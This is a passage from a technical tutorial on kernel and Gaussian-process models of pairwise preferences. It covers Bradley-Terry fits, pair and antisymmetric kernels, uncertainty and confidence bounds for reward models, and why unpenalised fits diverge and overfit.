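One can also set up the same fit by estimating the difference function h(x, x') = f(x) − f(x') directly, instead of the utility f, using the pair kernel and its norm. Pásztor and colleagues prove that ‖h‖ = ‖f‖, assuming the kernel's eigenfunctions average to zero over the domain. The eigenfunctions are the functions φᵢ in the expansion k(x, x') = Σᵢ γᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x'), where the weights γᵢ are positive. Kayal and colleagues cite the equality without the assumption.

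Without some assumption, a utility f and its difference function h need not have the same norm. Adding 1 to every value of k leaves the pair kernel unchanged, because the pair kernel adds two values of k and subtracts two others. But the new kernel's function space contains the constant functions. A nonzero constant utility has a positive norm, while its difference function is zero everywhere and has norm zero. In general, ‖h‖ is the smallest norm among all utilities with the same differences. The two norms therefore agree for every f exactly when the space contains no constant function except zero.

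The zero-mean assumption excludes constants, but the most common kernels don't satisfy it. If every eigenfunction averaged to zero, the average of k(x, x') over all pairs of points would also be zero, whereas the squared-exponential kernel is positive everywhere. That kernel is translation-invariant, so it is a counterexample to Pásztor and colleagues' claim that the assumption holds automatically for translation-invariant kernels on symmetric domains.

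Their conclusion still holds for that kernel on an interval, but for a different reason. The functions in its space are analytic, so one that is constant on an interval is constant on the whole line. They also approach zero far out on the line, so that constant must be zero. The equality fails on a finite list of items. If 15, 19 and 20 °C were the only temperatures, the earlier utilities −1, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 2 would have the same squared pair norm, 2.3, although the second set has the larger item norm.

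None of this changes the estimate, because the penalised fit already uses the constant that minimises the item norm. Confidence bounds that assume ‖f‖ ≤ B also remain valid, since they rely only on ‖h‖ ≤ ‖f‖, which is always true.

### The estimate as a posterior peak

The minimiser of J is also the most probable utility under a Gaussian-process prior with covariance k/λ and the logistic link. To prove this, let f now stand for the vector of utilities at the n training items, and let G be their Gram matrix under k, which we take to be invertible. The prior covariance is G/λ, so the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

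Σᵢ ln(1 + e^−(f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ))) + (λ/2) fᵀG⁻¹f.

The smoothest function through these n values, the one with the smallest norm, has squared norm fᵀG⁻¹f. We can therefore minimise J over functions by minimising it over the n values, with fᵀG⁻¹f as the squared norm, and then taking the smallest-norm function through them. Given the values at the training items, the Gaussian process's most probable value at a new item equals this function's value there.

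Schölkopf and colleagues describe the general correspondence, which matches the loss to the likelihood and the penalty to the prior. "Peak" must here mean the peak at any finite set of items, since a Gaussian process has no density over whole functions.

Under the equivalence, λ sets the scale of the utilities before any data. If k(x, x) = 1, a typical utility is then about 1/√λ from zero, in log-odds. Setting λ = 1 implies mild preferences, and λ = 0.01 implies that most comparisons between dissimilar items are nearly certain.

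The posterior's peak doesn't show how much evidence supports it. If item 1 beats item 0 in a single comparison, the predicted probability that item 1 wins the next one is 58 per cent. If item 1 wins 59 of 100 comparisons, the prediction is 59 per cent. Under the Laplace approximation, the utility difference has a standard deviation of 0.81 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, but a user who sees only the peak can't tell which prediction is based on more data.

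Predicting from the posterior mode also tends to overstate confidence when the prior is wide. With λ = 0.01 and a single win, the mode gives a 96 per cent probability that the same item will win again, while averaging over the exact posterior gives 91 per cent. The mode alone also doesn't provide a marginal likelihood for choosing λ, so users of kernel logistic regression usually choose it on held-out data, as Zhu and Hastie do.

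In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) observe that the likelihood in Chu and Ghahramani's model depends on the utilities only through g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v). A Gaussian-process prior on f implies one on g, with the pair kernel as its covariance. The model is therefore ordinary Gaussian-process classification, in which each input is a pair of items and the label records which one won. The pair kernel, which Houlsby and colleagues call a preference judgement kernel, makes g(u, v) and g(v, u) perfectly anticorrelated, so the probabilities of the two possible outcomes always sum to one. In practice, software for Gaussian-process classification can be used to learn preferences by changing the kernel.

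### Logistic loss and hinge loss

Ranking support vector machines minimise almost the same expression. They keep the squared norm but replace ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the winner's utility minus the loser's, with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z). Both losses encourage a higher utility for the winner and grow roughly linearly with the error when the model is badly wrong, but only the logistic loss lets us recover a probability.

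Suppose A beats B with true probability p, and we have unlimited data and no penalty. The average logistic loss is smallest when the fitted difference z equals ln(p/(1 − p)), so p can be recovered from z. The average hinge loss for z between −1 and 1 is 1 + z(1 − 2p). This is linear in z, so the minimum is at z = 1 if p is above one half and at z = −1 if p is below it. Pairs that split 55 to 45 and 95 to 5 therefore both get z = 1. As Zhu and Hastie put it, the support vector machine estimates only the sign of p − 1/2.

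Sollich qualifies this in *Probabilistic methods for Support Vector Machines*. He shows that one can interpret a support vector machine as the peak of a posterior with a Gaussian-process prior, which lets one attach error bars to its predictions. The error bars come from the added probability model, and the fitted machine alone still supplies only the ordering.

The hinge loss offers sparsity in return. A comparison in which the winner's margin is above 1 gets a weight of exactly zero, so the program can discard it. Logistic weights (1 − pᵢ)/λ are never zero, so every comparison stays in the model, and each Newton step of a straightforward fit takes time proportional to m³. Zhu and Hastie reduce the computation by adding training points one at a time, each time choosing the one that most lowers the penalised loss, until further points barely lower it. In a simulated classification task with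 200 training points, their method kept 19 points and the support vector machine kept 130, with similar boundaries between the classes. Their method still kept only 18 or 19 points when they increased the training set to 800.

The two methods also converge as the penalty vanishes, provided some function in the space classifies all the training data correctly. The logistic fit then grows without limit, but Zhu and Hastie prove that its direction approaches that of the support vector machine with the widest margin. A user who sets λ close to zero on such data gets the support vector machine's ordering and probabilities near 0 and 1 that carry little information.

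### Preferences that run in circles

All the models so far give each item a single score. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) suggest that kernel utilities may be too restrictive and allow much more general functions, but these still score each item separately. Such functions cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

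Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, drop the score. They assign a number g(x, x') to each pair, set the probability that x wins to σ(g(x, x')), and require only that g(x, x') = −g(x', x). Their Gaussian-process prior on g has the kernel

k(u, v)k(u', v') − k(u, v')k(u', v)

for the pairs (u, u') and (v, v'). The first product is large when the first items of the two pairs resemble each other and so do the second items. The second product does the same with one pair reversed, and subtracting it makes g change sign when the items swap places. The kernel itself is older, and Chau and colleagues credit it to work on intransitive relations by Pahikkala and others. They prove that with a sufficiently rich k, such as the squared-exponential, functions built from this kernel can come arbitrarily close to any continuous antisymmetric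 function that fades to zero at infinity.

Take rock, paper and scissors, and suppose the item kernel is 1 for an item with itself and 0.5 for any two different items. Order the three pairs so that the winner comes first: rock over scissors, scissors over paper, paper over rock. The two kernels give these Gram matrices:

| | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Sum of each row |
|---|---|---|---|
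| Pair kernel from a utility | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Antisymmetric kernel | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A row sum of zero means that the three utility differences must add up to zero. If the judge follows the cycle every time, the best-fitting utility makes all three items equal and predicts 50 per cent for each pair, with a log loss of 0.69, however many comparisons there are. Under the antisymmetric kernel, all three values of g can be positive together. If g = z for each pair and the judge has seen each pair N times, the penalised fit solves N(1 − σ(z)) = λz/0.25. With λ = 1, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 69 per cent after ten rounds of the cycle and 91 per cent after a hundred.

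Cycles can appear even when every judge is consistent. If one judge ranks the items A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. A cycle in pooled data may therefore disappear once the model accounts for who made each judgement. Chau and colleagues emphasise that cycles can also arise when the criterion depends on the pair. For example, a feature of C may matter when C is compared with A but not when it is compared with B.

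They simulated this second case with 30 items, five features per item and one, two or five hidden types of item, with a separate utility function for each combination of types. As the number of types grew, the accuracy of the ordinary Gaussian-process preference model fell sharply, while the antisymmetric model's accuracy stayed roughly level. With one type, where a true ranking exists, the ordinary model was better when comparisons were scarce. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) repeats the simulation and adds a version with several utilities, in which one item beats another only if it is at least as good by every utility and better by at least one (Pareto dominance).

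Chau and colleagues also ran tests on four real datasets, each split 20 times into 70 per cent training and 30 per cent test data. Two record fights between male lizards, with each lizard described by its body measurements. The third covers American football seasons from 2000 to 2018, with each season fitted separately. The last is a network of computer-science papers, in which the model predicts which of two papers cited the other. The table gives the percentage of held-out outcomes that each method predicted correctly, with the standard deviation over splits. The two methods on the right combine the features of both items into one input and are trained on every pair in both orders.

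| Dataset | Items | Outcomes | Antisymmetric kernel | Utility kernel | Gaussian process, both orders | Logistic regression, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarf chameleons | 35 | 104 | 78 ± 6 | 51 ± 9 | 72 ± 8 | 71 ± 8 |
| Flat lizards | 77 | 100 | 83 ± 6 | 80 ± 9 | 78 ± 7 | 77 ± 9 |
| Football | 32 | 213 per season | 59 ± 3 | 51 ± 2 | 58 ± 3 | 65 ± 3 |
| Citations | 1,025 | 1,000 | 74 ± 2 | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 2 | 62 ± 2 |

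The antisymmetric kernel beat the utility kernel on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the flat-lizard data. Chau and colleagues take this as evidence that violations of a single ranking are ubiquitous in real preference data.

The logistic regression results in the last column make that hard to accept. Logistic regression is linear in the features. When it is trained on every pair in both orders, its weights for the second item are minus those for the first, so its prediction depends only on w·x − w·x'. This is a Bradley-Terry model with a linear utility and, like the utility kernel, it can't represent a cycle. Yet it correctly predicted 71 per cent of the chameleon fights, where the utility kernel did no better than chance, and it had the best result on football. Something other than the assumption of a ranking must have limited the utility kernel's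 accuracy on those two datasets. It could have been the use of a single length-scale for all the features, or a poor fit of that length-scale.

The antisymmetric kernel beats logistic regression by seven points on the chameleon data, or about two fights in a test set of 31. Its lead on the citation data is larger, at 12 points, but the linear model may simply be too inflexible for 128 text features. The fairest test for cycles would compare two equally flexible and equally well-tuned models, one with a utility and one without. None of the four datasets records people's stated preferences.

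More direct evidence comes from a 2015 study of search-engine evaluation by Zoghi and colleagues, which Chau and colleagues cite. In most of its cases, no ranking algorithm beat each of the others more than half the time. If a single utility with one highest-scoring algorithm had generated the results, that algorithm would have done so.

Even where dropping the utility improves the fit, there may be no best item, so a recommender or an optimiser needs a further rule, such as choosing the item most likely to beat a random opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that rule produces a three-way tie. If the items can be ranked within groups but not across them, the matrix of fitted g values has rank at most twice the number of groups. Chau and colleagues use this to find the groups. In simulations with two and three groups, their method assigned more items to the correct group on average than two alternatives,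 except when nearly every pair had been compared.

The antisymmetric model also has far more room to overfit, because an antisymmetric table for 30 items has 435 free entries, while a utility has 29 free differences. It learns less about other pairs from each comparison. In the three-item example, the prior correlation between "item 1 against item 0" and "item 3 against item 0" is 0.41 under the utility kernel, because a loss lowers item 0's standing against everyone, but 0.16 under the antisymmetric kernel. The antisymmetric model can also fit noise as if it were a real cycle. If three items are equally good and a judge flips a coin for each pair, the results form a cycle one time in four. With the kernel from the rock-paper-scissors example and λ = 0.01, the model would then give each of the three outcomes a 91 per cent probability of repeating, while a utility model would give 50 per cent.

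We can combine the two kernels by adding a constant c to the item kernel before forming the antisymmetric kernel. The products then expand into the original antisymmetric kernel plus c times the utility pair kernel. A large c favours rankings but still allows cycles when the data strongly support them. Chau and colleagues used the plain squared-exponential kernel, which corresponds to c = 0 and gives rankings no special treatment. This may partly explain why their model performed worse than the ordinary one when a true ranking existed and comparisons were few.

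## What the built-in uncertainty measures

The posterior variance shows how much evidence lies behind a prediction. For the logistic model with λ = 1, the Laplace approximation gives the utility difference between any two items the variance

v − cᵀ(K + W⁻¹)⁻¹c.

Here v is the prior variance of that difference, c contains its prior covariances with the m differences for the recorded comparisons, and K is the Gram matrix of the pair kernel. The diagonal matrix W contains a weight wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for each comparison, where pᵢ is the fitted probability of the judge's choice. As in the probit model, the subtracted term is the part of the prior variance that the comparisons explain.

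### Distance and near-certainty

Suppose Alice has compared 15 and 19 °C twenty times and chosen each ten times. The kernel is the same as before, with a length-scale of 2 °C and a prior variance of 1. Each comparison has weight 0.25, so the twenty together are equivalent to one direct measurement of f(19) − f(15) with noise variance 1/(20 × 0.25) = 0.2. The table shows how much they reduce the uncertainty about other pairs.

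| Utility difference | Prior variance | Explained | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(19) − f(15) | 1.73 | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| f(20) − f(15) | 1.91 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| f(22) − f(15) | 2.00 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| f(23) − f(15) | 2.00 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| f(27) − f(15) | 2.00 | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| f(35) − f(27) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

One degree beyond 19 °C, the remaining variance has more than doubled. At 27 °C the comparisons give no information about f(27), and the 0.39 comes entirely from the information they give about f(15). In the last row the comparisons explain nothing, so the variance stays at its prior value of 2.00. The user set that value by choosing the kernel, so it is not evidence about Alice.

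The weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the slope of the logistic curve at the fitted difference. It is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when the fitted probability is 99 per cent, so about 25 such near-certain outcomes add as much information as one even match. Because the curve is nearly flat at large differences, utility differences of 5 and 7 imply choice probabilities of 99.3 and 99.9 per cent, which take a great many choices to tell apart. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights in a reward model that sends its uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model.

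The logistic weight is the same whichever item wins, but the probit weight w depends on the outcome. It is 0.01 when the favored item wins (z = 3) and 0.93 when that item loses (z = −3).

A large variance in the utility difference doesn't always mean an uncertain prediction. Suppose a judge compares a pair 100 times, and the prior variance of the pair's utility difference is 4. If the result is 50 to 50, the posterior standard deviation of the difference is 0.20. If it is 99 to 1, the fitted difference is 3.9 and its standard deviation is 0.68, more than three times as large. But the logistic curve is nearly flat there, so this larger spread becomes a smaller one in probability. The lopsided pair has a predicted probability of 98 per cent, give or take about 1 point, while the even pair has 50 per cent, give or take 5. Ranking the predictions by the variance of the utility difference alone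 would therefore wrongly put the lopsided pair as the more uncertain.

### The variance of a difference

A utility on its own also has a posterior variance, and software will happily print it. For predicting a comparison, though, the relevant quantity is

Var[f(a) − f(b)] = Var f(a) + Var f(b) − 2 Cov(f(a), f(b)).

After Alice's twenty comparisons, f(15) and f(19) each have a variance of 0.61, and their covariance is 0.52, so their difference has a variance of only 0.18. More comparisons of the same two temperatures would push the variance of the difference towards zero, but they could not bring either separate variance below 0.57. The remaining uncertainty is about the shared level of the two utilities, which no comparison between them can reduce.

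We can make the shared level as uncertain as we like. Adding 100 to every value of the item kernel raises every posterior variance and covariance by exactly 100. The standard deviation of f(19) goes from 0.8 to 10, while every predicted choice and every variance of a difference stays the same.

A reward model that scores single responses has a free constant for each prompt. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes it difficult to assign the model a prior, and that its uncertainty is therefore ill-posed. They also warn that large disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task, may reflect real uncertainty or may arise because the models settled on different but equivalent solutions. They prefer a model that takes both responses as input and outputs a single preference score.

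The objection is correct about single scores. If one ensemble member scores two answers 3.1 and 2.4, and another scores them 7.1 and 6.4, the members differ by 4 points on each answer but agree perfectly on the comparison. Penalising each answer by its own standard deviation also causes trouble. With variances of 0.2 and 1, the second answer's penalty is larger by 0.55. Adding the constant 100 to the kernel leaves comparisons unchanged but shrinks that gap to 0.04, so the strength of the penalty depends on a number that the data can't determine.

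The claim does not hold for every model that scores single responses. A Gaussian process with a proper prior has a well-defined posterior even for the constant, though that posterior is mostly or entirely the prior. The constant cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so we can interpret the variance of the difference without knowing the constant. With an ensemble, taking the difference within each member before computing the spread also removes the ambiguity. A pairwise model needs a prior too. As Xu and colleagues note, its preference function is unique only where there are data, and elsewhere its uncertainty depends on assumptions, as the scorer's does.

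The objection still applies to comparisons across prompts, such as the one between the tax answer and the limerick. If every training pair compares two responses to the same prompt, the model's estimate of the offset between two prompts, and its uncertainty about that estimate, come mostly from its prior.

Some methods ignore the covariance even when they predict comparisons within one prompt. They compute an interval for each utility, then pair the highest plausible f(a) with the lowest plausible f(b), and the reverse. *RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for reward models, computes its preference bounds this way and counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap.

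Suppose Alice compares 19 °C with 15 °C a million times and chooses 19 in 80 per cent of them. Under the joint posterior, the probability that she chooses 19 is 80 per cent, to within a fraction of a point. But the standard deviations for the two temperatures, taken separately, are still 0.75 each, and combining their 95 per cent intervals gives bounds of 17 and 99 per cent. Because the intervals overlap, the prediction would count as unconfident, and another million comparisons wouldn't change that.

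Such bounds are conservative, since the standard deviation of a difference is never larger than the sum of the separate standard deviations. The two are equal when the utilities are perfectly anticorrelated. *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This pushes the scores towards being equal and opposite, which should reduce the overestimate of uncertainty. But the problem remains for any pair with positively correlated scores. The clearest case is an item compared with itself, where two separate intervals give a range around 50 per cent although the answer is exactly 50. Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid this by defining uncertainty directly on the difference. Their measure is the largest disagreement about f(a) − f(b) among all utility functions that still fit the data, which is zero when a and b are the same item.

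### Credible intervals and confidence bounds

A 95 per cent *credible interval* contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability. If we drew many utility functions from the prior and simulated a judge for each, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. This coverage is an average over the prior, so it may be much lower for a particular judge with unusual tastes.

A 95 per cent frequentist *confidence bound* must hold for at least 95 per cent of repeated datasets from the same judge, whichever utility function in a stated class that judge has. In the kernel literature, the class usually consists of all functions with norm at most B.

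Neither assumption implies the other. A random draw from a Gaussian process usually has no finite norm, so the functions that the Bayesian treats as typical lie outside the frequentist's class, whatever B is. But with high probability, a draw lies within a small distance of some function whose norm is bounded, if the bound is large enough. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) relies on this fact.

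Kayal and colleagues state a confidence bound for kernel logistic regression on comparisons (their Theorem 4.7). It makes these assumptions:

- The user knows the kernel, whose values never exceed 1, and the true utility has norm at most B.
- The choice of which pairs to compare did not depend on the judge's answers.
- The bound concerns one pair, fixed in advance.

Let g be the true utility difference for that pair and ĝ the fitted one. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

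|σ(ĝ) − σ(g)| ≤ L · (B + ½√(2κ ln(2/δ)/λ)) · s,

where L is the steepest slope of the logistic curve, which is 1/4, and

s² = v − cᵀ(K + λκI)⁻¹c.

The term with B accounts for the bias from the penalty, which pulls the fit towards zero. The square root accounts for the noise in the answers. The formula for s² has the same form as the posterior variance, except that λκ replaces the separate noise variances 1/wᵢ.

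One step of the proof looks incomplete. It applies a standard inequality for sums with fixed weights to the error, expressed as a weighted sum of the noise in the m answers. These weights aren't fixed, because they depend on the fitted utility, which depends on the answers. The theorem may well be true, but that step needs a further argument.

### The curvature constant

The constant κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs of items, where p is the true probability that one item is preferred to the other. For a pair whose utilities differ by d, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^d + e^−d, which is 4 for an even match. If utilities span −5 to 5, the largest difference is 10 and κ is 22,028. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which uses a similar bound for linear utilities, interprets κ as the difficulty of learning from nearly deterministic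 feedback. κ also grows when judges compare longer sequences of actions. In the setting Pavlovic and colleagues consider, each action is worth between 0 and 1, and κ again reaches 22,028 with ten actions per sequence.

If one comparison is repeated N times, the noise term in the bound is about 0.34·κ/√N for large N and δ = 0.05. With κ = 4, this matches Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for estimating a coin's bias, and about 180 comparisons reduce the noise term to ten percentage points. With κ = 22,028, the same precision requires 5.6 billion comparisons.

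Estimating a single probability takes far fewer than the bound's 5.6 billion answers. The bound is this loose because it combines the worst features of different pairs. It assumes that every comparison comes from the flattest part of the curve, where an answer gives the least information about the utility, and that every answer is as noisy as a fair coin flip. No pair has both features. The variance of an answer is p(1 − p), which is also the slope of the curve, so answers are nearly free of noise where the curve is flat. This is why the probability for the 99-to-1 pair was known more precisely.

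*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) exploited this for linear utilities, with an inequality of the Bernstein type, which uses the actual variance of each answer instead of the largest possible one. Its bound depends on the number of features, and a kernel can have infinitely many. Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025), in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, removed that dependence. They replace k(x, x') with a weighted kernel,

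√(slope at x) · k(x, x') · √(slope at x'),

so each observation counts according to the slope at its own point. Their feedback concerns one option at a time, but the pair kernel turns a comparison into feedback of that kind. They still assume a known kernel and a known bound on the norm.

Another way to shrink κ is to avoid comparisons in which one item is very likely to be preferred. Kayal and colleagues do this by discarding items that are clearly not the best. Once every remaining preference probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4, κ is at most 16/3.

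The guarantees rarely apply to the intervals that programs use. In one experiment, Kayal and colleagues scaled the utility differences to between −3 and 3, set λ to 0.05, and multiplied s by 1. Under their theorem, a 95 per cent bound would need a multiplier above 7. For restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp, they scaled the utilities to between −3 and 3 and tuned the multiplier to 0.1. The theorem would require about 30 if both extreme ratings occur. The smaller multipliers are sensible for finding good restaurants quickly, but the resulting intervals have no proven coverage.

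### When earlier answers decide the next question

Many programs choose the next comparison based on the answers so far, which breaks the second assumption of the theorem. Suppose a program compares a new item with an equally good rival, drops it if it loses, and otherwise compares the two once more. The new item loses the first comparison half the time, wins and then loses a quarter of the time, and wins twice a quarter of the time. Its observed win rate averages 37.5 per cent, although its true probability of winning is 50 per cent. The average is too low because a loss in the first comparison ends the data collection, so no later win can offset it.

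Pásztor and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this. Whatever rule picked the pair, the noise in the next answer still averages zero given everything that came before. A running sum with this property is called a martingale, and there are inequalities that limit how far it can stray at any time. Pásztor and colleagues apply one to the whole weighted sum of noise, then convert the result into a bound on preference probabilities. It has the same form as before, with the multiplier

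L · (4B + 2√(2κ(γ + ln(1/δ))/λ)).

The bound holds simultaneously for all pairs and after every number of comparisons, so a program can check it after any comparison and decide then whether to stop. To hold this broadly, the bound includes the factor of about four and the new term γ, the *maximum information gain*. This is the largest value that ½ ln det(I + K/(λκ)) can take for the given number of comparisons, and it measures how many different things there are to learn under the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, γ grows like a power of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For rougher kernels with many input features, it grows much faster, and the bound widens with it.

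The proof also requires the fitted utility to have norm at most B, which the penalty doesn't ensure. Pásztor and colleagues therefore replace the fit with a nearby function that satisfies the limit, though they skip that step in their experiments. Kayal and colleagues instead get their narrower bound by restricting the program to pick pairs within each round by s alone, which does not depend on the answers in that round.

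A credible interval needs no correction for adaptively chosen questions, provided the program chose each pair using only answers in the dataset. The likelihood is then the same product of probabilities as for a fixed list of questions, so the posterior is also the same. The interval's accuracy still depends on the prior and the noise model being right.

### When the kernel is wrong

Suppose Alice likes a room best at 21 °C, and her utility falls off on both sides as f(x) = −(x − 21)²/10. She makes 100 comparisons between temperatures two degrees apart, all between 15 and 20 °C, and the results match her true probabilities as closely as whole numbers allow:

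| Comparison | Warmer room chosen | True probability | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 against 15 °C | 22 of 25 | 88% | 79% |
| 18 against 16 °C | 21 of 25 | 83% | 79% |
| 19 against 17 °C | 19 of 25 | 77% | 79% |
| 20 against 18 °C | 17 of 25 | 69% | 79% |

An analyst fits a logistic model with the linear kernel k(x, x') = xx', which allows only straight-line utilities. The fitted slope is 0.65 per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The estimated utility difference between 30 °C and 20 °C is therefore 6.5, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 4.2 to 8.9. This interval corresponds to a probability between 98.4 and 99.99 per cent that Alice would choose 30 °C. The true difference is −8, so she would choose the hotter room only about 3 times in 10,000.

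The posterior variance does not indicate the error. Under a linear kernel, the predicted difference in utility and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the temperature gap, so the model's confidence in the direction of the difference is the same ten degrees from the data as next to it. Under a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of 2 °C, the utility at 30 °C would have kept almost all of its prior variance.

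The comparisons do not reveal the mistake either. Alice's preference for warmer rooms weakens across the four rows of the table, but a chi-square test of the linear fit gives 3.5 on 3 degrees of freedom, which is unremarkable.

The confidence bounds also fail, but more slowly. Her utility isn't in the linear kernel's function space, so the theorem's first assumption is false. The width s depends on which pairs she compared, not on how she answered, so a poor fit can't widen it. With a realistic κ, the bound would stay too wide to mislead anyone for a very long time, but with enough comparisons it would still narrow around the linear model's prediction of about 99.9 per cent.

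Pásztor and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they compared the confidence bounds of several algorithms on the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local peaks. The algorithm that assumed a linear utility kept choosing poor options at the same rate.

One remedy is to widen the interval to allow for the distance between the true function and the nearest one the kernel permits. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) gives a bound of this type for numerical measurements, building on work by Bogunovic and Krause. The user has to supply a valid limit on that distance. In Alice's case, the limit would have to cover the error at 30 °C, so the user would already need to know that the straight line fails there.

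The paper also points out that an interval can be miscalibrated even when this distance is zero, because the covariances or the noise level may be wrong. An error in the kernel's scale is enough to cause this. If the standard deviation of the utilities is twice what the prior assumes, a 95 per cent credible interval for an item far from all the data contains its true utility only 67 per cent of the time.

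## What a fixed kernel predicts about overfitting

If we fix the kernel before training, the labels can't change which items the model treats as similar. The amount of overfitting then depends on the kernel, the penalty and the list of comparisons, and we can derive much of it mathematically. A reward model learns which items to treat as similar during training, so the same predictions may not apply to it. Still, several of them match what developers have measured.

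### When the best fit is infinite

Hamilton and colleagues assume that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. This is equivalent to assuming that a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison is *strongly connected*, meaning that the arrows lead from any item to any other. In 1957 Lester Ford proved that the Bradley-Terry fit without a penalty is finite and unique, apart from the free constant, if and only if this graph is strongly connected. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives a modern statement of the theorem.

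As Alice's single choice showed, the fit diverges when one group of items has never lost to the rest. Conversely, suppose the graph is strongly connected. Any change to the utilities other than a constant shift lowers some item i relative to some item j. Along a path of arrows from i to j, at least one winner must then fall relative to the item it beat. Continuing the change in the same direction drives the probability of that result toward zero, so the best fit must be finite.

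*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) treats this as a case of separation in logistic regression, where the weights diverge because some weighted sum of the inputs sorts the outcomes without error. When Ford's condition fails, the items split into strongly connected clusters. Utility differences stay finite within a cluster but become infinite between clusters linked by a comparison.

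Ford's condition requires upsets, which can be rare. If two items' utilities differ by 5, the better item has a 51 per cent chance of winning all of their first hundred comparisons. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) derives criteria under which Ford's condition holds with high probability for any pattern of comparisons. Earlier results of this kind required many comparisons and a narrow range of utilities. Even a finite fit may be poor, because its error depends on how efficiently information spreads through the comparison graph, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explains.

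Preference data for language models usually fail the condition completely. If every response appears in only one comparison, the graph consists of disconnected arrows, each joining two responses. Asking a labeller to rank several answers to one prompt doesn't help, because a ranking contains no cycles.

A kernel doesn't prevent the divergence by itself. The squared-exponential kernel is strictly positive definite, so the Gram matrix of any distinct items is invertible. Its function space therefore contains a utility with any values we choose at the training items, including one that puts every winner z above its loser. The total log loss over m comparisons is then m·ln(1 + e^(−z)), which goes to zero as z grows. This works for any labels, even random ones.

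### What a prior does to a winning streak

Suppose one item beats another n times, and their utility difference z has prior variance 2, as it would for two unrelated items with variance 1 each. The posterior peak balances the pull of the wins against the pull of the prior:

n(1 − σ(z)) = z/2.

| Wins in a row | Difference without a prior | Difference with the prior | Predicted probability of another win |
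|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | infinite | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| 100 | infinite | 3.91 | 0.98 |

The difference grows roughly as the logarithm of n, so the prior matters a lot after one win and very little after a hundred. The prior also makes the estimate much steadier. If the favourite loses comparison 101, the fit without a prior drops from infinity to 4.61, while the fit with the prior drops from 3.91 to 3.56.

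Other methods also keep the estimates finite. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) alters the win counts so that the comparison graph is always strongly connected. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) runs tournaments among arguments written by a language model and puts a symmetric prior on their strengths, so that undefeated and winless arguments keep finite scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a neural reward model with a penalty for departing from a prior, and proves that the best output is then a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The paper concludes that this guarantees against overoptimisation, but that conclusion is too strong because a finite score difference can still have the wrong sign.

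*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of this. Three options have true utilities 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one of options 1 and 3. Option 3 wins its comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the fit without a penalty puts option 3 infinitely far above option 1, so choosing the option with the highest score gives the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem of this kind in which the expected log loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large at least 9 per cent of the time.

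If we give each utility an independent prior with variance 1, the infinity goes away. The model now gives option 3 a 55 per cent chance of beating option 1. The true figure is 27 per cent, so the model still narrowly ranks the wrong option first. With a prior variance of one half, option 1 comes out narrowly ahead. The prior reliably prevents an absurd probability, but whether it also corrects the ranking depends on the variance we choose.

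Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if everyone prefers one answer to another, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite difference between their scores, even with unlimited data. In a small sample, a true preference of 80 per cent can easily look unanimous, since three comparisons all favour the better answer 51 per cent of the time. They argue that reward models avoid the worst of this because developers underfit them in practice, which keeps the scores finite.

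They expect more trouble for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model and so loses the benefit of that underfitting. Consistent with this, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained DPO and a weighted variant on 100,000 samples and found that both got worse when training continued on the full dataset. The paper suggests overfitting to the training prompts as a possible explanation but doesn't test it.

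### Log loss gets worse before ranking accuracy does

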